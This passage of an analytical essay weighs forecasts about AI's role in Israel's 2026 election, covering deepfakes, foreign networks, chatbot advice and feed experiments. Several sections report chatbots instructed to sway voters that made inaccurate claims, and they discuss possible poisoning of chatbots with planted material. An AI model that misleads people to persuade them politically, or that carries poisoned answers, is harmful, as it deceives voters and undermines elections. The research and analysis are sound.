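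She argues that live turnout data turns a campaign into a feedback system. The campaign can work out when to send a message, stop contacting everyone who has already voted, and see within the hour whether the message worked. She illustrates this with two invented scenarios.

In one, a polling official reads a voter's identity number aloud and an observer types it into an app. As the voter steps behind the screen, his phone vibrates with a video chosen for him. One man hears a party leader's cloned voice say he has quit the race, and votes before the leader denies it. An Arab voter gets a text claiming that a camera can see which slip he takes.

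The other scenario is a controlled experiment. At 17:08 a system picks 6,000 people in three towns who have not voted and probably support the other side. It divides them into four groups of 1,500. One group hears about long lines, another sees a video of a disturbance at a polling station, and a third gets a fake message from a mayor about a technical fault. The fourth gets nothing. At 17:30 the system compares turnout, finds that the video kept people at home, and sends it more widely.

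She cites existing tools to support the scenarios. According to a 2022 marketing video for Elector, an Israeli voter-management app, the system can choose a call script within four seconds of an update. In 2024 the security company Sophos published a test in which an AI model wrote political messages from detailed personal profiles and, in one case, falsely attributed a position to the campaign. Anat Ben-David, who has also studied Elector, describes in The Seventh Eye how activists became part of a monitoring system by entering information about friends and relatives. Ben-David's work supports the concern about surveillance but does not show that the data can change votes.

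The opinion's claims about effects are its weakest part. One of its commercial examples is a Nespresso campaign that the company credits with a 15% rise in capsule sales, but persuading a coffee drinker to buy capsules is much easier than changing a vote. Some of the messages in her scenarios are also harmless or useful, such as a genuine campaign video or the offer of a ride to the polls. She considers giving parties the data with rules on its use, but argues that the committee had too little time to write such rules and that nobody can reverse a vote afterwards. Her argument is a good reason for caution in one election but a weaker basis for a permanent policy.

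Both the opinion and her earlier essay mention WhatsApp. The essay opens with a fake voice message, apparently from someone the voter knows, saying that violence has broken out at the polling station. Such a message persuades because of who seems to have sent it, and it spreads by forwarding, so regulating the design of feeds would not stop it. It is also hard to document, and what researchers reported about this election is not enough to judge either the live targeting or the fake voice message.

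### Labels and the volume of AI content

Shwartz Altshuler's forecast about regulation was too pessimistic. In December 2025 she predicted that no new law would pass before the vote, that Sohlberg, as a conservative judge, was unlikely to press for one, and that campaigns would do what they wanted. In 2026 the Knesset member Eitan Ginzburg drafted a bill on digital and AI-based propaganda, and in June the Israel Democracy Institute (2026) advised the Knesset on regulating digital tools in campaigns. Sohlberg eventually issued temporary rules himself. They required a prominent label on campaign material created or substantially altered digitally, if people could mistake it for the real thing. Videos had to carry the label throughout, and recordings a warning at the beginning and end. The rules followed his own reasoning about deception rather than her total ban.

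Politicians and parties used AI in the campaign despite the labels. Kennedy reports that researchers at the Open University of Israel analyzed more than 50,000 of their social media posts and found AI-made content in almost 15% of them. Likud used it most, in just under a third of its posts. Kennedy calls all of this content deepfakes, but one of her examples is a baby with Mansour Abbas's face, which deceives nobody and so fits Dror's view. The figures support the warning about slopaganda, at least on volume.

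It is less clear that AI made the posts more popular. Ifigenia Moutzi, who studies disinformation, told Kennedy that AI-made election posts from early October received nearly three times as many likes as other posts. But Netanyahu used AI in more than a quarter of his posts, so the comparison may partly reflect the size of his following. After the vote, Einhorn (2026) concluded in *בחירות ה־AI הראשונות הסתיימו. מה למדנו מהן?* that the parties that published more AI content did not always get a bigger response.

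### Foreign networks

The evidence of foreign interference is stronger. FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks disinformation, found Iranian networks behind most of the campaigns it identified and Russian networks behind some, according to an AFP report in Al-Monitor (2026). In nearly a fifth of the campaigns, Israeli media reported some of the false information as genuine. This matches a route Shwartz Altshuler describes in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel's First Elections in the Age of AI*, from Telegram to X to the top of the evening news.

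On October 22 the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, announced that it had identified and removed several accounts trying to influence the election. It did not name the countries behind them (Rad, 2026, *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say*). In The Jerusalem Post, security officials also accused Turkey, but they did not identify the accounts or say whether the Turkish government directed them.

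These cases confirm that foreign networks posed as Israelis. They do not show whether AI-written variations helped the networks escape detection, because undetected accounts cannot be counted. Detection did not always lead to removal. FakeReporter repeatedly told Meta about an Iranian-run fan group for an Israeli lawmaker, but the group stayed online, according to Ynetnews' *Foreign-run social media 'sleeper cells' trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns*. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026) found that, as of March, the state had no comprehensive policy on foreign digital influence and had put no authority in charge of the issue.

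### Chatbots as political advisers

In a survey, a quarter of Israelis said they were considering or intending to use a chatbot to choose a party, so her prediction that voters would turn to chatbots was reasonable. Shortly before the vote, Ynet gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same political positions and asked each for a recommendation. The answers differed, depending on how each chatbot interpreted the positions. The Ynet columnist Keren Shahar found that four leading models gave cautious answers to an anonymous user but confident ones about the right party once the user was identified. Both were informal tests by journalists, but they suggest that a voter's choice of chatbot, and the information it has about the voter, can affect the advice. Walla reported that a senior official of the Central Elections Committee asked technology companies to avoid recommending parties.

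Neither test found poisoning. The chatbots could disagree for ordinary reasons, such as different training or different readings of a party's platform. To detect poisoning, researchers would have to trace an answer to planted material. No such case from this election has come to light, so her warning about poisoning remains plausible but unconfirmed.

### Election day and the dispute over the result

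On election day Netanyahu shared a Channel 14 report about unusually heavy voting in Arab areas, accompanied by a picture of a crowd at a polling station in the Arab town of Sakhnin. Ynet reported the next day that the picture had drawn more than two million views and that FakeReporter had found it was made with an AI image generator. In another post Netanyahu urged right-wing voters to go to the polls because Arab turnout was high.

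This case confirms much of what Shwartz Altshuler feared and somewhat weakens Dror's argument, although he was more confident about video than about photographs. It differs from her scenarios, in which anonymous fakes kept people at home. Here a prime minister and a television channel spread a fake that could frighten supporters into voting. Her proposed ban would not have covered the picture, because it showed voters rather than a political rival. The case best supports her fourth reason, that parties may prefer to benefit from fabrication.

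Much of the day's deception did not require AI. Netanyahu shared another Channel 14 report, illustrated with a crumpled ballot slip, alleging that people were spoiling right-wing parties' slips. The Central Elections Committee checked and found no evidence of systematic damage. An anonymous Telegram channel with 123,000 followers falsely claimed that a truck was carrying eight million shekels in cash for Ra'am voters. An X account revived a false story that the spiritual leader of Israel's Druze community had told its members to vote Likud.

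According to FakeReporter, the misleading posts it studied drew more than three million views in total. That figure doesn't show whether the posts changed anyone's vote, and the same person may have seen several of them. Sharon Haleva-Amir, a communications scholar at Reichman University, told Kennedy that "we will not be able to know" whether AI affected the outcome, because the systems that distribute the material are opaque.

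Netanyahu finished ahead but without a majority, according to IBTimes UK's *Netanyahu Faces Election Deadlock as Eisenkot Calls for His Exit* (2026). By the next day, government supporters, including his son Yair Netanyahu, were claiming that turnout figures in Arab towns made no sense and pointed to fraud, bribery or foreign interference. FakeReporter called the claims unfounded. Shwartz Altshuler had correctly said before the vote, on a Times of Israel podcast, that efforts to delegitimize the results had already begun. She had also imagined forged footage of hackers changing the count, but the dispute was about real turnout figures.

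Her warning about the liar's dividend has less support, since no clear example has emerged from the campaign. In February the right-wing politician Avigdor Liberman posted an AI image of Netanyahu holding hands with Abbas. Netanyahu called it a doctored AI photo and replied with a real picture of Liberman meeting Abbas. His denial was true, so the exchange is not an example of the liar's dividend. Shwartz Altshuler has not yet publicly assessed her forecasts. On November 20 the Israel Democracy Institute's *Elections in the AI Era* page listed her essays from before the vote but no assessment from after it.

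## What surveys and experiments show about trust, feeds and chatbots

### Trust in the media

In 2016, 24% of Israelis said they trusted the media, down from about half in 2003, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's annual Israeli Democracy Index. Trust rose to 28% in 2017, 31% in 2018 and 36% in 2019, but fell to 22% by 2022. Hermann, Yohanani and colleagues (2025) put it at 27% in *The Israeli Democracy Index 2025*, based on interviews with 1,569 adults in May 2025. With a margin of error of about 2.5 points, that is hard to distinguish from the 2016 result.

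In *Public trust in mass media*, the institute's copy of her 2017 *Viewpoint* article, Shwartz Altshuler warned that the first rise in trust might be a one-time upturn, and the later figures justify her caution. She also called the earlier decline "a troubling indicator but also a happy one", because it suggested that people understood the media better. That is harder to check, because someone who has learned how newsrooms work may give a pollster the same answer as someone who has heard a politician call them corrupt.

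A year later, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Cautious Optimism for the Established Media* offered two main explanations for the recovery. The first was that social media had lost its appeal, so the public wanted a "responsible adult" to make sense of events. The second was that Netanyahu's attacks on the press had led his opponents to defend it. The second explanation fits the numbers better. Between 2016 and 2018, trust in the press rose from 34.5% to 62.5% on the Jewish Left but only from 10% to about 15% on the Right. In 2025 it was 53% on the Left and 14% on the Right. If the first explanation were correct, trust should have kept growing as the platforms' problems became better known, but it fell after 2019.

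In The Jerusalem Post's *Is hatred of the media linked to government mistrust?*, Shwartz Altshuler has also pointed to "a strong correlation" between trust in the media and trust in other institutions. The 2025 results support this for the courts but not for the government. On the Right, 21.5% trust the Supreme Court and 34% trust the government. On the Left, 83% trust the court and hardly anyone trusts the government. Many respondents seem to be naming the institutions they think are on their side, so the figure for trust in the media is a poor measure of how well journalists do their work.

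She led a more detailed survey during the Gaza war, limited to Jewish Israelis. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Media and Social Media Consumption, Trust, and Literacy*, average trust in the media was 46%, far above the Index figure. Only 35% trusted Channel 14, but 85% of its own viewers did, and roughly a quarter of those viewers watched no other television news. The institute calls this an information bubble. It formed around a television channel, where editors choose the same broadcast for everyone, so political camps can separate without a recommendation algorithm.

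In the same survey, only 45% trusted the social networks where they got news, while more than 60% of WhatsApp and Telegram users trusted their groups of family, friends and coworkers. That trust could make fake WhatsApp messages persuasive, and rules on feeds would not apply to them.

### What Israelis use and what they expect

In May 2026 the Israel Internet Association, a nonprofit, found that 88% of Israelis used ChatGPT, up from 85% a year earlier, according to CTech's *ChatGPT reaches 88% usage in Israel, beating Instagram*. Daily use had fallen to 35% of users. The same survey found that a quarter of Israelis might use AI to help choose a party, with a higher share among Arab respondents (39.6%) than Jewish ones (22.2%).

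CTech's *AI Enters the Israeli Election* describes the voting question as covering AI tools "or another online service", so some of that quarter may have had an ordinary party-matching website in mind. Considering a tool also doesn't mean following its advice.

The second CTech article reports on a survey of 1,005 people. About 71% said they had encountered election-related fake news frequently or occasionally, and 48.2% said the same about AI being used to harm or defame someone. The share reporting fake news was similar on the Right (73.3%), in the Center (69.5%) and on the Left (68.9%). These answers reflect what respondents thought was fake, so they leave out forgeries that respondents believed and include any true reports they dismissed as fake.

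Many people also expected interference long before the election. In a May 2025 survey by Hermann and colleagues, 56.5% thought it quite or very likely that Israeli politicians or groups would try to sway the result "by improper means". The figure for foreign states was 49.4%, but the wording in that question was "in various ways" rather than "by improper means". The Israel Democracy Institute's *Ensuring the Integrity of the 2026 Elections* cites both numbers as signs of deep polarization and public suspicion.

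None of these surveys measures harm. To do that, researchers would have to show that people who encountered AI fakes or used chatbots changed their beliefs or behavior as a result. Respondents were predicting attempts at interference, and foreign networks did later pose as Israelis, so their suspicion was partly accurate. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Special Review of Public Opinion Ahead of 2026 Elections* reports that 65% of respondents in the same survey still expected free and fair elections.

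### Hostility between Right and Left

Shwartz Altshuler's argument about feeds is mostly about affective polarization, meaning dislike and distrust of people on the other political side rather than disagreement over policy. The share of Israelis who named the tension between Right and Left as the country's most acute rose from 9% in 2012 to 49% in 2025.

The rise was uneven, however. The share fell from 39% in 2020 to 24% in 2022, when 61% chose the tension between Jews and Arabs. Respondents can pick only one tension, so a crisis in one area lowers the share who choose the others. The swings suggest that political events affect the answers a great deal, since recommendation algorithms were still in use in 2022.

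Questions about personal relationships come closer to measuring dislike. Among Jewish respondents, 48% would find it difficult to accept a partner with opposing political views, compared with 26% for a close friend and about 10% for a neighbor or coworker. This suggests that most Israelis tolerate political opponents in daily life better than talk of a divided nation implies. But the share who agreed that it was better to keep quiet about politics among strangers rose from 38.5% in 2016 to 56% in 2025.

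That silence may matter online. Shwartz Altshuler took part in a round table at Reichman University whose organizers concluded that algorithms amplify a few extreme voices while most users only watch. This could plausibly explain how a feed makes a country look angrier than it is, but the organizers presented it as expert opinion and proposed a working group to find out how much escalating political talk there was in the first place. Despite its title, *How recommendation systems lead to polarization* describes a project in which three researchers at Tel Aviv University ask whether social networks change people's opinions or merely reflect them, and it gives no results.

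### Experiments that change the feed

The best evidence on the effects of feeds comes from the United States, where researchers have changed the feeds of randomly chosen users and compared them with users whose feeds stayed the same. Academics working with Meta ran the largest of these experiments around the 2020 presidential election.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. They moved a random share of them from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Neither their affective polarization nor their views on issues changed significantly.

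Nyhan and colleagues tested how echo chambers affect people's attitudes in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, they cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. They found no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

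These results count against the simplest version of Shwartz Altshuler's claim, in which a company could calm its users by switching off the algorithm. They are less decisive about the algorithm's role over many years, because the change to the feed lasted only three months and the participants' friends, politicians and newspapers carried on as before. If politicians become more extreme because outrage spreads well, as her program argues, a user with a chronological feed is still exposed to those politicians. Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison probably contained less misinformation than usual.

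Research on X, formerly Twitter, supports her more. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared what the platform's algorithm showed 806 users in early 2023 with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose. These findings directly support her statement that such systems favor rage, for which she had given only famous examples. The difference is clear but moderate, since about half the political posts in the chronological feed already expressed anger.

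During the 2024 US campaign, Piccardi and colleagues tested whether seeing more or fewer hostile posts changes how people feel about the other party (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Their browser extension, which did not need X's cooperation, used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved those posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this with roughly three years of change in American attitudes. The effect is small for any one person, and the study does not show whether it lasts. Still, the experiment is the clearest support for Shwartz Altshuler's view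 that ranking can affect how citizens feel about one another.

In a longer experiment on X, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved toward more conservative positions on several current issues, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching to the chronological feed did not move users back, perhaps because the algorithm had already led them to follow new accounts, which stayed in their feeds. Neither switch changed affective polarization. The results fit Shwartz Altshuler's essay about Musk better than her essays about rage. For her, they are arguably more worrying than polarization, because they suggest that a platform's owner can shift opinion and that a later correction may come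 too late.

The experiments also point to a difficulty for design regulation. A chronological feed spares officials from judging posts, but studies that tested one did not find that it reduced hostility between the parties. Piccardi and colleagues did reduce hostility by using a model to classify posts as hostile. A law requiring this would face the same problem of definition as a ban on amplifying antisemitism. Letting users choose such a filter would avoid most of that problem, but the angriest users are the least likely to choose it.

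All of these studies took place in a country with two main parties. Israel has many parties and a deep national divide between Jews and Arabs, and a study from Bosnia and Herzegovina shows why that might matter. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic and colleagues (2021) paid users to leave Facebook for a week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, expecting attitudes to improve. People who left thought worse of other ethnic groups than people who stayed, apparently because those in less mixed areas had little offline contact with those groups. Many Jewish and Arab Israelis also live in separate towns.

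The choice of platform matters too. In Shwartz Altshuler's survey, 72% of those who got news from social networks named Facebook as a main or secondary source, and 12% named X. The studies that found little effect therefore reflect Israeli habits better than those that found an effect. X may still influence Israelis indirectly, through the journalists and politicians who use it.

### Chatbots that try to persuade

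A chatbot can answer objections, which a poster or a video cannot. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how much this helps.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for a candidate. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters shifted by around ten points. The chatbots persuaded mainly by offering facts and evidence, some of it wrong. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

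In the other, much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. They found that special training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that instructions on how to argue could make it up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective approach was to pack the conversation with factual claims. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

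These findings strengthen Shwartz Altshuler's warning that chatbots can influence politics. They weaken her warning that AI would gain power by fitting each message to a person's fears and hopes, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added little. A campaign might gain more from a chatbot that gives everyone the same long list of claims than from one that adapts its message to each voter's facial expressions.

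In both studies, participants marked a scale or stated an intention, usually minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked how they later voted. They had also agreed to take part and were paid to keep talking, whereas a real campaign must first get voters to open its chatbot. When Israelis ask ChatGPT about the parties, they are using a product that has not been instructed to argue for Likud. The experiments show what could happen if someone secretly gave a chatbot such an instruction. Chatbot poisoning would probably have less effect, because an outsider who plants articles online does not control how the model conducts the conversation.

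Some features of Israeli politics could make small shifts more important. Only 26% of respondents in the 2025 Index felt a party closely represented their views, and 34% said no party did. Such voters may be easier to move, at least between neighboring parties. Parties also need 3.25% of the vote to enter the Knesset, and in 2022 the left-wing party Meretz missed that threshold by roughly 4,000 votes. But few Israelis switch between the main political blocs, and a person who moves ten points toward a rival on a scale may still vote as before.

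### The argument that alarm does harm

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who are among the leading skeptics about AI's effect on elections, reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024 in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concluded that the predicted disaster had not happened and that traditional influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more than AI.

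They first argue that it is hard to persuade large numbers of people by any means. Voters form party loyalties early and interpret new information through them. Most political messages never reach their intended audience, because those people have so much else to read and watch. They cite a review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which estimated that the average effect on candidate choice was zero. They also cite an eight-month online campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters, which produced only very small differences in turnout. When researchers removed political ads from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout, polarization or opinions of the candidates. On this argument, cheaper AI content need not achieve more than expensive professional advertising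 does.

Simon and Altay think people overrate the danger partly because of the third-person effect, the tendency to believe that others are more gullible than oneself. Shwartz Altshuler's survey hints at this effect, since 56% of respondents were confident that they could tell fake news from factual reports and 70.5% said they had never regretted sharing something inaccurate. Simon and Altay also argue that alarm can encourage poor laws, reduce trust in democracy, and draw attention away from older threats such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials.

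The last point has some experimental support. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed Americans alarming accounts of disinformation, which made them less satisfied with democracy and more willing to accept heavy restrictions on online speech. Warnings from Israeli officials or researchers that AI is about to corrupt an election could have the same effect. No evidence connects the unfounded fraud claims that followed the 2026 vote to Shwartz Altshuler's writing, but people who have heard about hidden manipulation for a year may find such claims easier to believe.

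She has a good reply to Simon and Altay, who mostly ask whether AI changes how people vote. Her broader idea of election integrity includes confidence in the count, which a fake can damage without changing any votes. They also rely heavily on research about advertisements, and the chatbot studies that appeared five months after their paper found larger effects than ads usually have. She could even accept their point about lying politicians, since the fake picture from Sakhnin shows how easily AI can supply them with material.

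She has a weaker answer on the harm that alarm can do, because she describes frightening scenarios, such as her invented turnout experiment, before there is evidence that anyone has carried them out. That is reasonable in advice to an elections committee, which must plan for things that have not happened, but riskier in newspapers and podcasts, where the audience can do little except worry. She could reduce the risk by saying how likely each scenario is and by reporting afterwards which ones came true.
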